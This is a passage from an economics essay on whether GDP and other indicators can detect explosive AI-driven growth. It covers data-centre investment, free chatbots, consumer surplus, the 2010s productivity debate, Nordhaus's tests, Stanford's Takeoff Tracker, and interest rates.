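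They assume that most AI sales go to final users, because few ordinary companies were using much AI when they wrote. If that is right, sales on that scale would raise GDP within months. Korinek and McKelvey treat most AI services as intermediate inputs. Some of the disagreement may be about who rents the computers. An AI laboratory that rents them to train a model is making an investment, so the rent adds to GDP, whereas an insurer that rents the same computers to process claims is buying an input. Nobody has good data on how much of the rent falls into each category. Large customers also negotiate their own contracts, so quoted rents may overstate what cloud companies earn.

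AI servers wear out or become obsolete quickly, and GDP doesn't subtract the cost of replacing them. So over several years, their effect on net income should be much smaller than their effect on GDP.

### Could a building boom look like an AI explosion?

An investment boom can raise GDP before AI produces much of value. If American growth rose from 2% to 3% because companies were building data centres, a forecaster who had predicted that AI would make workers more productive would seem to be right. In Furman's model, an end to the boom and to the gains in AI shares would take about half a point off the following year's growth. That slowdown could come just as companies were learning to use AI well.

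Construction alone is very unlikely to produce a false report of explosive growth. For MacAskill to win his bet this way, data centres would have to raise US GDP per person by about 15% in a year. With 75% of the spending going abroad, that would require extra spending of about 60% of GDP, compared with the current total of 2.5%. Raising world growth from 3% to 30% would take extra investment worth 27% of world GDP in one year, or about $32 trillion at market exchange rates.

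The economy would also run out of workers and materials. Excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres, American private investment has already fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Over the past year, spending on nonresidential construction other than data centres and power fell by 13% after adjusting for costs. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% while investment in housing fell by 3.3%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall in housing investment to competition from data centres. Robots that could build data centres would remove this limit, but then the explosion in output would be real.

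### AI that changes how companies work

AI that companies use in their daily work is harder to find in the accounts. *Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) compares it to the steam engine. The paper points out that if statisticians had kept tables of what industries bought and sold during the Industrial Revolution, the tables would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton, but not the move of production from homes into factories. To record that, statisticians would have had to count factories and the people who worked in them.

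A drug company might pay a law firm $1 million a year for contracts, then start writing them with an AI system that costs $50,000. The national accounts would record lower value added in the legal industry and higher profit in the drug industry, without linking either change to AI. GDP would stay the same until the lawyers found other work or the drug company used the savings to produce more.

Statistical agencies could learn more by asking companies what AI services they buy. Most surveys record only whether a company uses AI. In two British surveys from 2023 and 2024, about one business in five said it was using or testing AI, but that could mean anything from one employee with a chatbot to an automated factory. Much AI also comes inside products that companies already buy, such as office software.

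Borders make the problem worse, because a company's staff, the AI company it pays and the data centre that runs the model may be in three different countries. Coyle and Poquiz argue that this makes it hard to tell which country's productive capacity has grown, and they call for much more detailed trade statistics. The accounts can also show opposite effects in two countries. If a French insurer pays $100 to use a model that runs in the United States, American exports and GDP rise by $100. French imports also rise by $100, so French GDP falls by $100 unless the insurer produces more. The world total changes only if the model is useful to the insurer or if the American company uses extra resources to supply it.

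National accounts don't label AI's contribution, but this matters little for a test of explosive growth. If AI made every industry produce 30% more cars, meals and operations, GDP would show the growth even if nobody could trace its source. Output that statisticians value at cost is a more serious problem, because AI can reduce that cost to almost nothing.

Suppose a bank spends $1 million on programmers to build a system for its own use. A few years later, AI can build an equally good system for $50,000, so the bank builds 20 of them for $1 million. The accounts record $1 million of investment both times. They show a 20-fold rise in real investment only if statisticians find that the price of such systems has fallen by 95%, which is hard to establish because nobody sells them. Coyle and Poquiz raise the same problem for films, advertisements and other creative work that AI can make at almost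 no cost. Similarly, if AI systems did a hundred times as much in-house research on the same budget, GDP might not show it until the results reached products.

### What BEA has found in its own data

BEA's detailed tables have no separate line for AI, although they distinguish three types of blade for powered circular saws. Highfill and colleagues propose a satellite account, which would add up the AI-related parts of categories such as chips, software and research without changing headline GDP. Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" is a private attempt at something similar. BEA (2026) promised in June to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. Britain's Office for National Statistics describes its own plans in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

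In the meantime, BEA economists have looked for indirect signs. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) compares industries that used a lot of AI in 2022 with the rest, and checks whether the gap between them changed in 2022 and 2023 compared with the years since 1998. Total factor productivity in the AI-intensive industries grew about 2 percentage points a year faster than expected from the earlier pattern, and output per hour grew about 1 point faster.

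Output did not grow significantly faster. The productivity gain came from using fewer inputs, with labour adding about 0.8 percentage points less to growth each year and purchased goods and services 1.6 points less. If AI caused this, it helped companies do the same work with less, and GDP would rise only once other companies hired the freed workers.

There are good reasons to doubt that AI was the cause. An industry counted as AI-intensive if at least about 7% of companies in its sector had used or tested AI, so more than 90% of companies in some of these sectors may not have used it at all. Only 11 industries qualified, and the data cover just two years of the AI period, with ChatGPT released near the end of the first year. When Highfill and Samuels classified industries by their AI use in 2018 instead, the productivity gain fell to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant,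 though the reduction in labour remained. They describe the results as preliminary.

Highfill and Samuels also studied prices, in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (2026). Prices in AI-intensive industries rose by about 2 percentage points a year less than the comparison predicted, partly because labour and materials added less to costs, and the result held with the 2018 classification. The paper does not claim that AI caused the difference. Lower prices are how AI used inside companies should eventually raise real GDP, since they let customers buy more. But the evidence is not independent of the first paper. Both use the same industries, years and accounts, and in those accounts faster productivity growth implies slower price growth unless input costs change. Inflation was also unusually high in 2022, and it may have affected farms and hauliers more than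 publishers and consultants for reasons unrelated to AI.

A third paper, Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compares companies' expected use of AI with their actual use. Adoption was at first slower than companies had expected, then briefly faster, and has recently been close to expectations. Early adopters' reasons for using AI were also somewhat related to later changes in production, particularly more research and development. BEA's *Latest Research* lists another study, which relates workers' AI use in 2025–2026 to economic performance between 2016 and 2024. Because the performance came first, any link might only mean that thriving industries adopted AI faster.

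In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far, and that the recent improvement in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

The same question arose with computers. In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and Highfill and Samuels estimate that economists needed about 13 years to agree that computers had made a large contribution to growth. Part of the delay came from the statistics, which improved in the 1990s when BEA introduced chain-weighting and began to count software as investment, and BLS made more use of hedonic prices for computers. Waiting that long for better statistics is workable when change is slow, but an economy that doubled every year would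 be about 8,000 times as large after 13 years.

### Data and AI in the 2025 System of National Accounts

The new edition of the international guidelines now lists AI as a distinct type of software and treats data as an asset that companies can produce and own. Listing AI separately should have little effect on total GDP, because countries that follow the guidelines already count software as investment. It would mainly make AI easier to find in the accounts. Counting data as an asset will raise GDP.

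Suppose an online shop spends $2 million a year collecting and organising records of what its customers buy. At present, national accounts treat this as an ordinary business cost. Under the new rules, they also record the shop as producing a $2 million asset, so investment and GDP are both $2 million higher, though the shop has not changed what it does.

Statisticians will value data by adding up the cost of producing it, including labour, purchased inputs and wear on equipment, plus a mark-up for businesses that sell their output. Coyle and Poquiz accept that this is the most practical method but point out that the cost of training data does not reflect its value, which depends on how good the models trained on it are. For example, a cheap collection of text that makes a very profitable model possible would add almost nothing to GDP as an asset.

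If data production costs came to 2% of GDP, the change would raise the level of GDP by 2%. As with Nigeria's rebasing, growth would hardly change as long as the statistical office recalculated earlier years. If data production grew by 10% a year and the rest of the economy by 3%, including it would add about 0.14 percentage points to annual growth. Because the level changes, a forecast of the level of GDP in 2035 should specify whether it uses the definition of GDP in force when it was made.

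Countries can adopt the guidelines when they choose, and the United States has usually taken several years. BEA began counting software as investment six years after the 1993 edition recommended it, and research and development five years after the 2008 edition did. With a similar delay, data would enter American GDP in about 2030 or 2031. Other countries will switch in different years, so for a time world GDP will combine figures that include data with figures that don't.

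## Free services, unpaid work and the earlier dispute over missing growth

Even after countries start counting data as an asset, GDP will count most household consumption at the price people pay, and most people who use chatbots pay nothing. In May 2025, ChatGPT had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and 400 million weekly users, according to Coyle and Poquiz, so about 96% of its users added nothing to measured consumption.

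A free service has no share of spending and therefore no weight in real GDP, so its use can grow tenfold without raising GDP. The cost of running it doesn't raise GDP either. If an AI company pays a data centre $10 to answer a free user's questions, the data centre's value added rises by $10 and the AI company's falls by $10. Selling adverts doesn't bring the service into household consumption, because statisticians treat adverts as an intermediate input that the advertiser buys.

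Non-profit organisations are an exception because BEA counts what they give households as consumption. *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) puts Wikipedia's contribution at about $0.2 billion in 2011.

### How a free chatbot can lower GDP

Suppose a household pays a tax adviser $300 a year. One year it uses a free chatbot instead and gets an equally good tax return. It spends $200 of the saving on restaurant meals and keeps the other $100 in the bank.

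| | With the adviser | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Tax advice | $300 | $0 |
| Extra restaurant meals | $0 | $200 |
| Added to GDP | $300 | $200 |
| Left in the bank | $0 | $100 |

GDP falls by $100, and so does real GDP if other prices stay the same, because statisticians record that the household has stopped buying tax advice. Yet the household has the same tax return as before, plus $200 of extra meals and $100 in savings. If statisticians instead treated the chatbot as the old service at a new price of zero, they would record the same amount of tax advice and $200 more of meals, so real GDP would rise by $200.

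The fall may be temporary, because the adviser can find other clients or another job, and a bank can lend the $100 to a company that invests it. If the household had spent the whole $300, GDP would not have fallen. Free AI therefore lowers GDP only by the part of the money saved that nobody spends, and mostly while displaced workers look for other work. If free AI replaced services worth 2% of GDP in one year and households spent two-thirds of what they saved, GDP would be about 0.7% lower than otherwise.

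Annual shipments of digital cameras fell from 121 million in 2010 to 24 million in 2016 because people were taking photos with their phones. Suppose someone used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone, and now buys a $300 phone that includes an equally good camera. Measured spending falls by $200, even though the buyer is $200 better off. Statisticians can correct for this by treating the new phone as a better product, and BLS began making hedonic adjustments to smartphone prices in January 2018. They can't do this for a free chatbot, because it has no price to adjust.

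### Work that moves between home and market

GDP leaves out most of what people do for themselves and their families. Americans aged 15 and over spend only about 15% of their time, or 24% of their waking time, in paid work, according to Byrne and colleagues. Measured output can therefore change a great deal when a task moves between unpaid and paid work.

In the early twentieth century, many American families paid domestic workers to cook and clean. By the middle of the century they did these tasks themselves, which lowered GDP relative to the amount of cooking and cleaning people did. Washing machines and other appliances then helped women move from unpaid housework into paid jobs, which raised GDP. More recently, tax software has moved work from paid preparers back into the home.

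AI could move work into GDP or out of it. If a family pays $100 a month for a robot that cooks and cleans, GDP rises by $1,200 a year, although the family eats the same meals and has the same clean floors. The family also gains free time, which GDP doesn't count. If it buys the robot for $10,000 instead, GDP rises by $10,000 in the year of purchase, minus the cost of any imported parts, and the robot's later work adds nothing. If housework and care moved rapidly into paid services, GDP would therefore grow faster than what people actually receive, whereas free AI tutors and advisers would have the opposite effect.

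The United States publishes a satellite account that estimates the value of unpaid housework, but it has no such account for what people do at home with free digital services.

### Measuring value by asking people to give something up

Economists measure the benefit of a free service by its consumer surplus, the difference between what it is worth to its users and what they pay. They can estimate this by offering people money to stop using the service. The smallest payment someone would take is called their willingness to accept.

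In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) use such payments to build a companion to GDP that includes the benefits of new and free goods. An earlier version of the paper (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 2,885 American Facebook users in 2016 and 2017. Each person chose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a randomly assigned sum between $1 and $1,000. People had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers acted on the choices of one in every 200 participants, and checked online that those who had agreed to stop did so.

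Half of users would have given up Facebook for $42.17 a month, or about $506 a year. The simpler of the two versions of GDP-B adds this to national income:

total income = nominal GDP + (yearly payment × number of users)

Including Facebook, which had 202 million American users, adds $102 billion to the 2017 GDP of $19.39 trillion. It adds nothing in 2003, before Facebook existed. With Facebook included, total income grew by 29.50% between the two years after inflation, compared with 28.82% for GDP alone, a difference of 0.05 percentage points a year.

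The second version also estimates the price at which nobody in 2003 would have wanted the 2017 version of Facebook. The researchers' preferred price of $2,152 a year adds 0.11 points a year. But other methods gave prices from $780 to $8,126, which would add from about 0.01 to almost 0.4 points.

### What is generative AI worth to its users?

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied this approach to chatbots. They asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person saw one of seven amounts between $1 and $500. The question was hypothetical, unlike in the Facebook experiment.

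| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average payment required per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment required per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Estimated US users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The annual total is the average monthly payment multiplied by the number of users and by 12. A third survey, of 2,000 people in July 2026, raised the total to $183 billion, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* The average payment fell slightly between March and July, so the increase came from new users.

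A small group accounts for much of the value. In March 2026, 12% of people refused even $500. The calculation counts each of them as needing exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 average. The total is far too low if those people would have demanded $2,000, but too high if some of them refused because the money wasn't real.

For Facebook, the researchers had used the median so that extreme answers would not distort the result. Using the median for AI in March 2026 would give $11.48 × 12 × 115.3 million, or about $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published total. Coyle and Poquiz also mention valuing free use at the price of the paid version. About three-quarters of the people in the March survey had no paid subscription. At $20 a month, their use would be worth about $21 billion a year. This probably overstates what the free version is worth to many of them, since they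 have chosen not to pay $20 for the better one.

Even the largest of these totals, $183 billion, is about 0.6% of American GDP. It rose by $67 billion in a year, so counting all of it would have added about 0.2 percentage points to growth.

### Why consumer surplus can't simply be added to GDP

Nearly everything people buy gives them consumer surplus. A household might pay $40 a month for water and demand many thousands of dollars to go without it, but GDP counts only the $40. Adding the surplus from chatbots to GDP while leaving out the surplus from water, electricity and antibiotics would make AI look far more important than it is. Adding the surplus from everything would not give a sensible total either, because someone could demand a year's income to give up water and another year's income to give up electricity.

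GDP uses market prices because they reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers. People use a free service until a little more of it is worth nothing to them, so zero is the correct weight for small changes in the use of an existing free service. The argument for an adjustment is stronger when a free service first appears or improves greatly. In theory, statisticians should then estimate the lowest price at which nobody would have used it and count the fall from that price to zero, as the second version of GDP-B does.

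The level of the surplus is also a poor measure of growth. Free chatbots could be worth $183 billion every year without adding to growth after the first year, just as a factory with constant output adds to growth only in its first year. Some of the value people report may also already be in GDP. Almost half of the people in the March survey used AI for work, and if it helped them produce more, their employers' sales would include part of the benefit.

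Byrne and colleagues add that much of the value of free services comes from the user's own time. They compare this with playing football with one's children, where GDP includes the ball but not the time spent playing. On this view, a search engine or a social network makes people better at producing things for themselves, which raises their welfare without raising market output. The difference matters because governments can't tax these benefits to pay for pensions.

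Supporters of GDP-B largely accept that GDP measures production, not welfare, and see this as the reason to publish a second measure. They also argue that when people replace paid goods with free ones, they consume at least as much as before, but some of that consumption goes unmeasured. Some would go further and include free services in household consumption, valued at their production cost. Doing this for free, advertising-funded media would raise the level of American GDP by about 0.5% and barely change its growth.

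### The missing trillions of the 2010s

Economists had already spent several years arguing about whether official statistics were missing growth from free digital services. Output per hour in American businesses grew by 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004, but only 1.3% from 2005 to 2015. The second period brought smartphones, social networks and online video, so the slowdown seemed odd. In 2015, Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist, and Jan Hatzius and Kris Dawsey of Goldman Sachs were among those who argued that much of the slowdown was not real, because the statistics were missing the new products.

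Measurement error could explain the slowdown after 2004 only if the statistics had become worse. An error that takes one percentage point off growth every year makes growth look too low, but it can't make growth appear to slow down. The statistics were already flawed before 2004. For example, video recorders and mobile phones entered the American consumer price index about a decade after people started buying them, by which time their prices had fallen by about 80%.

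Byrne and colleagues looked for measurement errors that had grown over time. They re-estimated the prices of computers, communications equipment and software, counted more kinds of business investment, and made rough corrections for online shopping, faster internet connections and other changes. Most of the corrections raised estimated growth, but together they raised it more before 2004 than after, which made the slowdown slightly larger.

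The main reason was that the United States was making far fewer computers after 2004, even though official price indexes missed at least as much of the improvement in computers as before. For an imported computer, the price error affects investment and imports equally, so it cancels out in GDP. Productivity growth had also slowed in industries whose output is fairly easy to measure, such as manufacturing and retailing.

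Free digital services added to people's welfare by the equivalent of perhaps 0.3% of GDP a year. But annual productivity growth had slowed by about 1.75 percentage points, so even if these services belonged in GDP, they could make up for only about a sixth of the slowdown.

### Syverson's four tests

Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, estimated that US output would have been at least $3 trillion a year higher if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. The working paper, Syverson (2016), put the shortfall at $2.7 trillion for 2015, or about $8,400 per American, and tested in four ways whether GDP statistics could be missing that much output from digital products.

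First, he compared 30 countries. Productivity growth slowed in 29 of them, by an average of 1.2 percentage points a year. If unmeasured digital output were the cause, the slowdown should have been larger in countries that used or produced more digital technology. He found no relationship between the size of the slowdown and either the share of households with broadband or the size of the technology industry.

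He then collected estimates of the consumer surplus from the internet. Most were below $135 billion a year. The largest came from valuing the time people spend online. He made this estimate as generous as he could by valuing every hour of leisure at the average after-tax wage, which gave $842 billion of new surplus since 2004, less than a third of the missing $2.7 trillion.

The third test concerned the companies that would have had to produce the missing output. Real value added in computer manufacturing, information and computer services grew by 64% between 2004 and 2015, but it would have had to grow by about 380% to account for the whole gap. That would mean these industries' prices fell by 9.3% a year, rather than the 1.4% shown in official indexes.

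Finally, Syverson compared the two sides of the national accounts, gross domestic income and GDP. If companies were paying workers to make products and giving them away, the wages would appear in gross domestic income but the products would not appear in GDP. Income did exceed GDP by an average of 0.4% of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap had opened in 1998, when productivity was still growing fast, and it came from unusually high profits, not from wages.

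Syverson did not consider any one of these tests decisive. The second is the weakest because it depends on surveys and on assumptions about the value of time. The first and fourth depend on neither, and they support the same conclusion.

### When a new company's product replaces an old one

A third group of economists did find a large error, but in how statisticians handle products that disappear. When another company's product replaces one they were tracking, statisticians often assume that the old product's price changed by as much as the prices of similar products that survived. But products usually disappear because something better or cheaper has come along, so this assumption misses some of the improvement.

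Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2018) give an example in which spending grows by 4%. The prices of 80% of products rise by 4%. Another 10% are improved versions from the same companies, and their prices fall by 6% after adjusting for quality. The last 10% are better products from new companies, and their prices also fall by 6%. True inflation is

(0.8 × 4%) − (0.2 × 6%) = 2%

Statisticians who leave out the last group find inflation of 2.9%. They report real growth of 1.1% when it is really 2%.

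To estimate the size of this error, the economists looked at how quickly existing producers lose customers to new ones. If consumers move away from the products whose prices statisticians can follow, the new products must be better value. With S for the surviving producers' share of spending, and σ for how easily buyers switch between products,

missing growth = ln(S before / S after) / (σ − 1)

If σ is 4, for example, a 1.5% fall in the survivors' share in one year means that statisticians have missed about half a percentage point of growth.

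Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019) estimated these shares from employment at American businesses in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*. They found that official statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013, equal to roughly a third of measured productivity growth. Most of the missing growth came from hotels and restaurants rather than technology. The error grew after 2005, but only by about a tenth of the amount needed to explain the slowdown.

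Most economists who studied the question therefore concluded that American statistics understate growth and have done so for decades, but that the slowdown after 2004 was real.

### Could AI be different?

The studies of the 2010s show that GDP statistics did not omit $3 trillion of output from one set of technologies. Korinek and McKelvey argue that the statistics might omit much more output from AI because, unlike earlier technologies, it may not need people to work alongside it.

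The older estimates support this argument in one respect. People benefit from a social network only by spending time on it, and their time is limited. Syverson's largest estimate of the surplus from the internet relied on the value of that time, so the surplus could never have become many times larger. An AI agent that prepares a tax return, plans a renovation or tutors a child takes much less of its user's time, and one person could have dozens of agents working at once.

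His test of price indexes is also less reassuring for AI. It seemed implausible that the prices of digital products had fallen by 9.3% a year when the official figure was 1.4%. For AI services, the estimates discussed earlier range from 7% to 94% a year, so an error of that size is plausible. But those services are still a small part of the economy, and Korinek and McKelvey agree that ordinary national accounts handle AI adequately for now.

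There are good reasons to expect the same outcome again. If AI replaces workers, many of its users will be businesses that sell cars, meals and medical care, and GDP will include any extra output it helps them sell, even if the AI itself was free. Free services also need funding. Advertising was only about 1.3% of American business output in the 2010s, which limits how much free AI it could fund unless running AI becomes extremely cheap. People who save money by using free AI will probably spend most of the savings on something else.

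For explosive growth to go unnoticed, statisticians would also have to miss a very large amount of output. If the American economy grew by 30% while official figures showed 3%, they would have missed new output worth 27% of GDP, or more than $8 trillion, in a single year. By comparison, the surplus from generative AI rose by $67 billion in the year to July 2026. New companies replacing old ones could not easily hide that much growth either. With σ at 4, existing producers would have to lose half of their market share in one year, and statisticians would notice such a large change long before they knew how to measure it.

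Free AI is a bigger problem when GDP is used to test forecasts of smaller changes in growth. One percentage point of American growth is about $310 billion. If households replaced that much spending on advisers, tutors and software with free AI in a year and saved the money, measured growth would be 3% instead of 4%.

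## Indicators that can be set beside GDP

Free AI and outdated price indexes can make GDP understate growth, and a construction boom can raise GDP before AI is very useful. Economists can check for both errors by watching other figures that an economic explosion should change, some of them before GDP. A 2026 presentation by Korinek lists the symptoms of a takeoff in order. First, science outside AI speeds up. Then mental work loses relative value, self-replicating robots lower the relative value of physical work, and finally the economy grows rapidly.

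### Nordhaus's six tests

The Nobel laureate William Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests of whether improvements in computing are about to make growth accelerate sharply. They come from a standard growth equation:

growth in output = α × growth in capital + (1 − α) × growth in labour

If capital grows by 12% a year, including improvements in quality, and labour doesn't grow, output grows by 4.8% when capital's share of income (α) is 0.4 and by 9.6% when it is 0.8. Higher output allows more investment in capital, so growth keeps rising. But α rises only if machines can easily replace workers, which means an elasticity of substitution above 1.

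| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus's result | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | A shift towards industries that automate easily |
| Rising productivity growth | Failed | A recovery, or inventions unrelated to AI |
| Rising capital share of income | Weakly passed | Higher rents or monopoly profits |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Failed | A recession that cuts output |
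| Rising share of computers and software in capital | Weakly passed | A data-centre boom |
| Rising productivity growth that the accounts miss | Failed | Worse price indexes |

Nordhaus estimated how long the indicators in the two passing tests would take to reach the levels expected in a singularity, which he defined as growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital receives about 80% of income. At its recent rate of increase, the American capital share would reach that level around 2100, and computers and software would take more than a century to dominate the capital stock. He concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". His data predate ChatGPT, and extrapolating past trends is a poor way to date a singularity because a singularity would break those trends.

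### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now runs a similar exercise every month. Its Takeoff Tracker, whose team includes Brynjolfsson and Trammell, still uses Nordhaus's tests of productivity, the capital share and information capital.

The lab dropped the elasticity test because up-to-date, consistent estimates are hard to produce. It dropped the test of unmeasured productivity because nobody publishes regular estimates, though it plans to add one based on GDP-B. The capital-output ratio is a problematic indicator because it could move either way. Companies may build up machines before those machines raise output much, which would raise the ratio. Later, each machine should produce more, which would lower it. In Trammell's robot economy, K robots produce A × K, so the ratio is 1/A, which falls as technology improves.

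The table shows the tracker's 12 indicators and their readings in June 2026. All of them should rise in an AI takeoff, though not at the same time.

| Indicator | When it should rise | What else could raise it | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | During the takeoff | A recovery or building boom | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | With output | Fuller use of existing factories | Neutral |
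| Output per hour growth | With output | Layoffs of less productive workers | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Years earlier, if investors expect it | Central banks, government borrowing | Neutral |
| Capital share of income | As machines replace workers | Rents, monopoly profits | Strong |
| Capital share along the supply chain, electronics | As chip and robot factories automate | High profits on chips | Neutral |
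| Highest such share in any industry | As any industry nears full automation | High commodity prices | Neutral |
| Information equipment, share of all equipment | Before output | A data-centre boom | Mild |
| Software, share of software and research assets | Before output | Cuts in research | Mild |
| Software and research, share of business assets | Before output | A long shift away from factories | Strong |
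| Primary energy use growth | With physical output | Cold weather, a recovery | Neutral |
| Electricity generation growth | As data centres and robots start work | Electric cars and heating | Mild |

The supply-chain measure is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across all stages of production. Suppose a robot sells for $100, and the company that makes it spends $50 on parts, pays $20 in wages and keeps $30 for the owners of its capital. If $35 of the $50 spent on parts also goes to owners of capital further back in the chain, the robot's share is 65%. At 100%, machines would make the robot, its parts and the materials in them without any human labour. The measure is probably the tracker's most direct test of self-replicating machines, and it hasn't risen.

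To score an indicator, the lab fits a straight trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and allows for deviations from the trend that last several periods. It then uses the model to simulate thousands of paths after 2019, centred on the trend's 2010 level instead of extending the trend, and compares the indicator's average over the past year with the simulated range. A reading between the 80th and 95th percentiles is mild evidence of takeoff, and a reading at or above the 95th is strong evidence. A reading at or below the 20th percentile is contradictory evidence, and any other reading is neutral.

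Because the range stays at its 2010 level, an indicator can become "strong evidence" just by continuing its earlier rise. The lab describes both strong readings, for the capital share and for software and research, as continuations of historical upward trends. These readings are consistent with a slow movement towards an automated economy, but they aren't signs of acceleration.

Some high readings will also occur by chance. If nothing had changed since 2010, 2.4 of the 12 indicators would, on average, be at or above the 80th percentile. If the indicators were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one strong reading. The actual count of five is higher than expected, but several indicators overlap, so they aren't five separate pieces of evidence. The lab sees no decisive evidence of takeoff.

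All of the 12 indicators except interest rates, energy and electricity depend on national accounts, as GDP does. If a bad deflator kept growth in AI services out of GDP, it would also keep that growth out of both productivity measures.

### What interest rates can reveal

Interest rates could give the earliest warning, because they depend on what people expect. Three economists, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, set out the argument in a January 2023 blog post and developed it that November in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now, and may want to borrow. If many people feel this way, lenders can charge more. The simplest version is the Ramsey rule:

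r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people prefer the present to the future, g is growth in consumption, and σ is how willing people are to let their consumption vary over time. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%. (This σ is not the elasticity between capital and labour.)

Fear of human extinction should also raise interest rates, since nobody would be alive to spend the savings. High rates therefore couldn't show whether investors expected AI to make them rich or kill them.

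The blog post estimated how much different expectations about transformative AI should raise the 30-year real interest rate. In its model, the economy grows by 1.8% a year until transformative AI arrives. The AI then has a 15% chance of causing extinction, and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
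| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual US rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or investors were badly wrong, in which case anyone who knew better could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

Real interest rates are much better for ruling out confident expectations of imminent transformative AI than for detecting modest ones. Real 30-year rates rose by two percentage points during 2022, which the post attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. A 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 should raise rates by less than that.

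The choice of bond also matters, because a one-year real rate mostly reflects what people expect over the next year. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cites a one-year real rate of 1.2% as "utterly at odds" with AGI within 20 years, but that rate is weak evidence about the 2030s or 2040s. The 30-year rate in the same paper, 1.6%, is more relevant.

Across countries, real interest rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. Chow and colleagues found that when expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. At that ratio, a jump from 2% to 30% growth would add about 15 points to the real rate, instead of the 28 points that a one-for-one ratio would add, which would still be enormous. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in rates, and forecasters did not expect anything like explosive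 growth in any country in the data.

### Why rates might not rise

Uncertainty can push rates down, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. If growth follows a normal distribution, the rule becomes

r = ρ + g/σ − variance/(2σ²)

Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and investors expect growth to average 5%, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. The real interest rate is then 1% + 5% − 4.5% = 1.5%, half the 3% it would be if investors were certain of 2% growth. A standard deviation this large would mean that investors considered a collapse in consumption a serious possibility.

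New goods could also keep interest rates low. If AI brings products that people badly want, an extra dollar may be worth as much to them in the future as it is today, so they will keep saving. Trammell's argument about GDP also relies on new goods, so with many new products, GDP and interest rates could both fail to show the change. Rates might also stay low if people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, since growth that makes everyone richer doesn't put them ahead.

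The gains from AI may be very unequal. Chow and colleagues think this matters little, because asset prices depend more on wealthy investors, who would have less reason to save. The economist Caleb Maresca reaches the opposite conclusion in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the risk-free rate falls to near zero, probably because AI enriches shareholders and buyers of safe bonds expect to lose out.

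There is some evidence that interest rates fall rather than rise on news of AI progress. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 release dates for major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks later. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

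In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations in which expected growth rises, including Maresca's and the idea that AI could improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. Their data can't show which explanation is right, but the study makes it hard to treat low interest rates as proof that investors expect ordinary growth.

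Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future profits, but it may also raise the interest rate investors use to discount them, and human extinction would make every share worthless.

### Electricity and energy

Energy figures, which also count in Barnett's bet with Sanders, don't depend on a price index, and robots, factories and data centres all need power. If output grows by 30% in a year and energy use by only 2%, energy use per unit of output falls by about 22%. This is possible if most of the new output is digital, but producing 30% more cars, houses and food with so little extra energy would be hard.

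Energy use is a weaker test of growth in computing. Nordhaus estimated that the electricity needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s. AI services could therefore improve enormously without a matching rise in electricity use.

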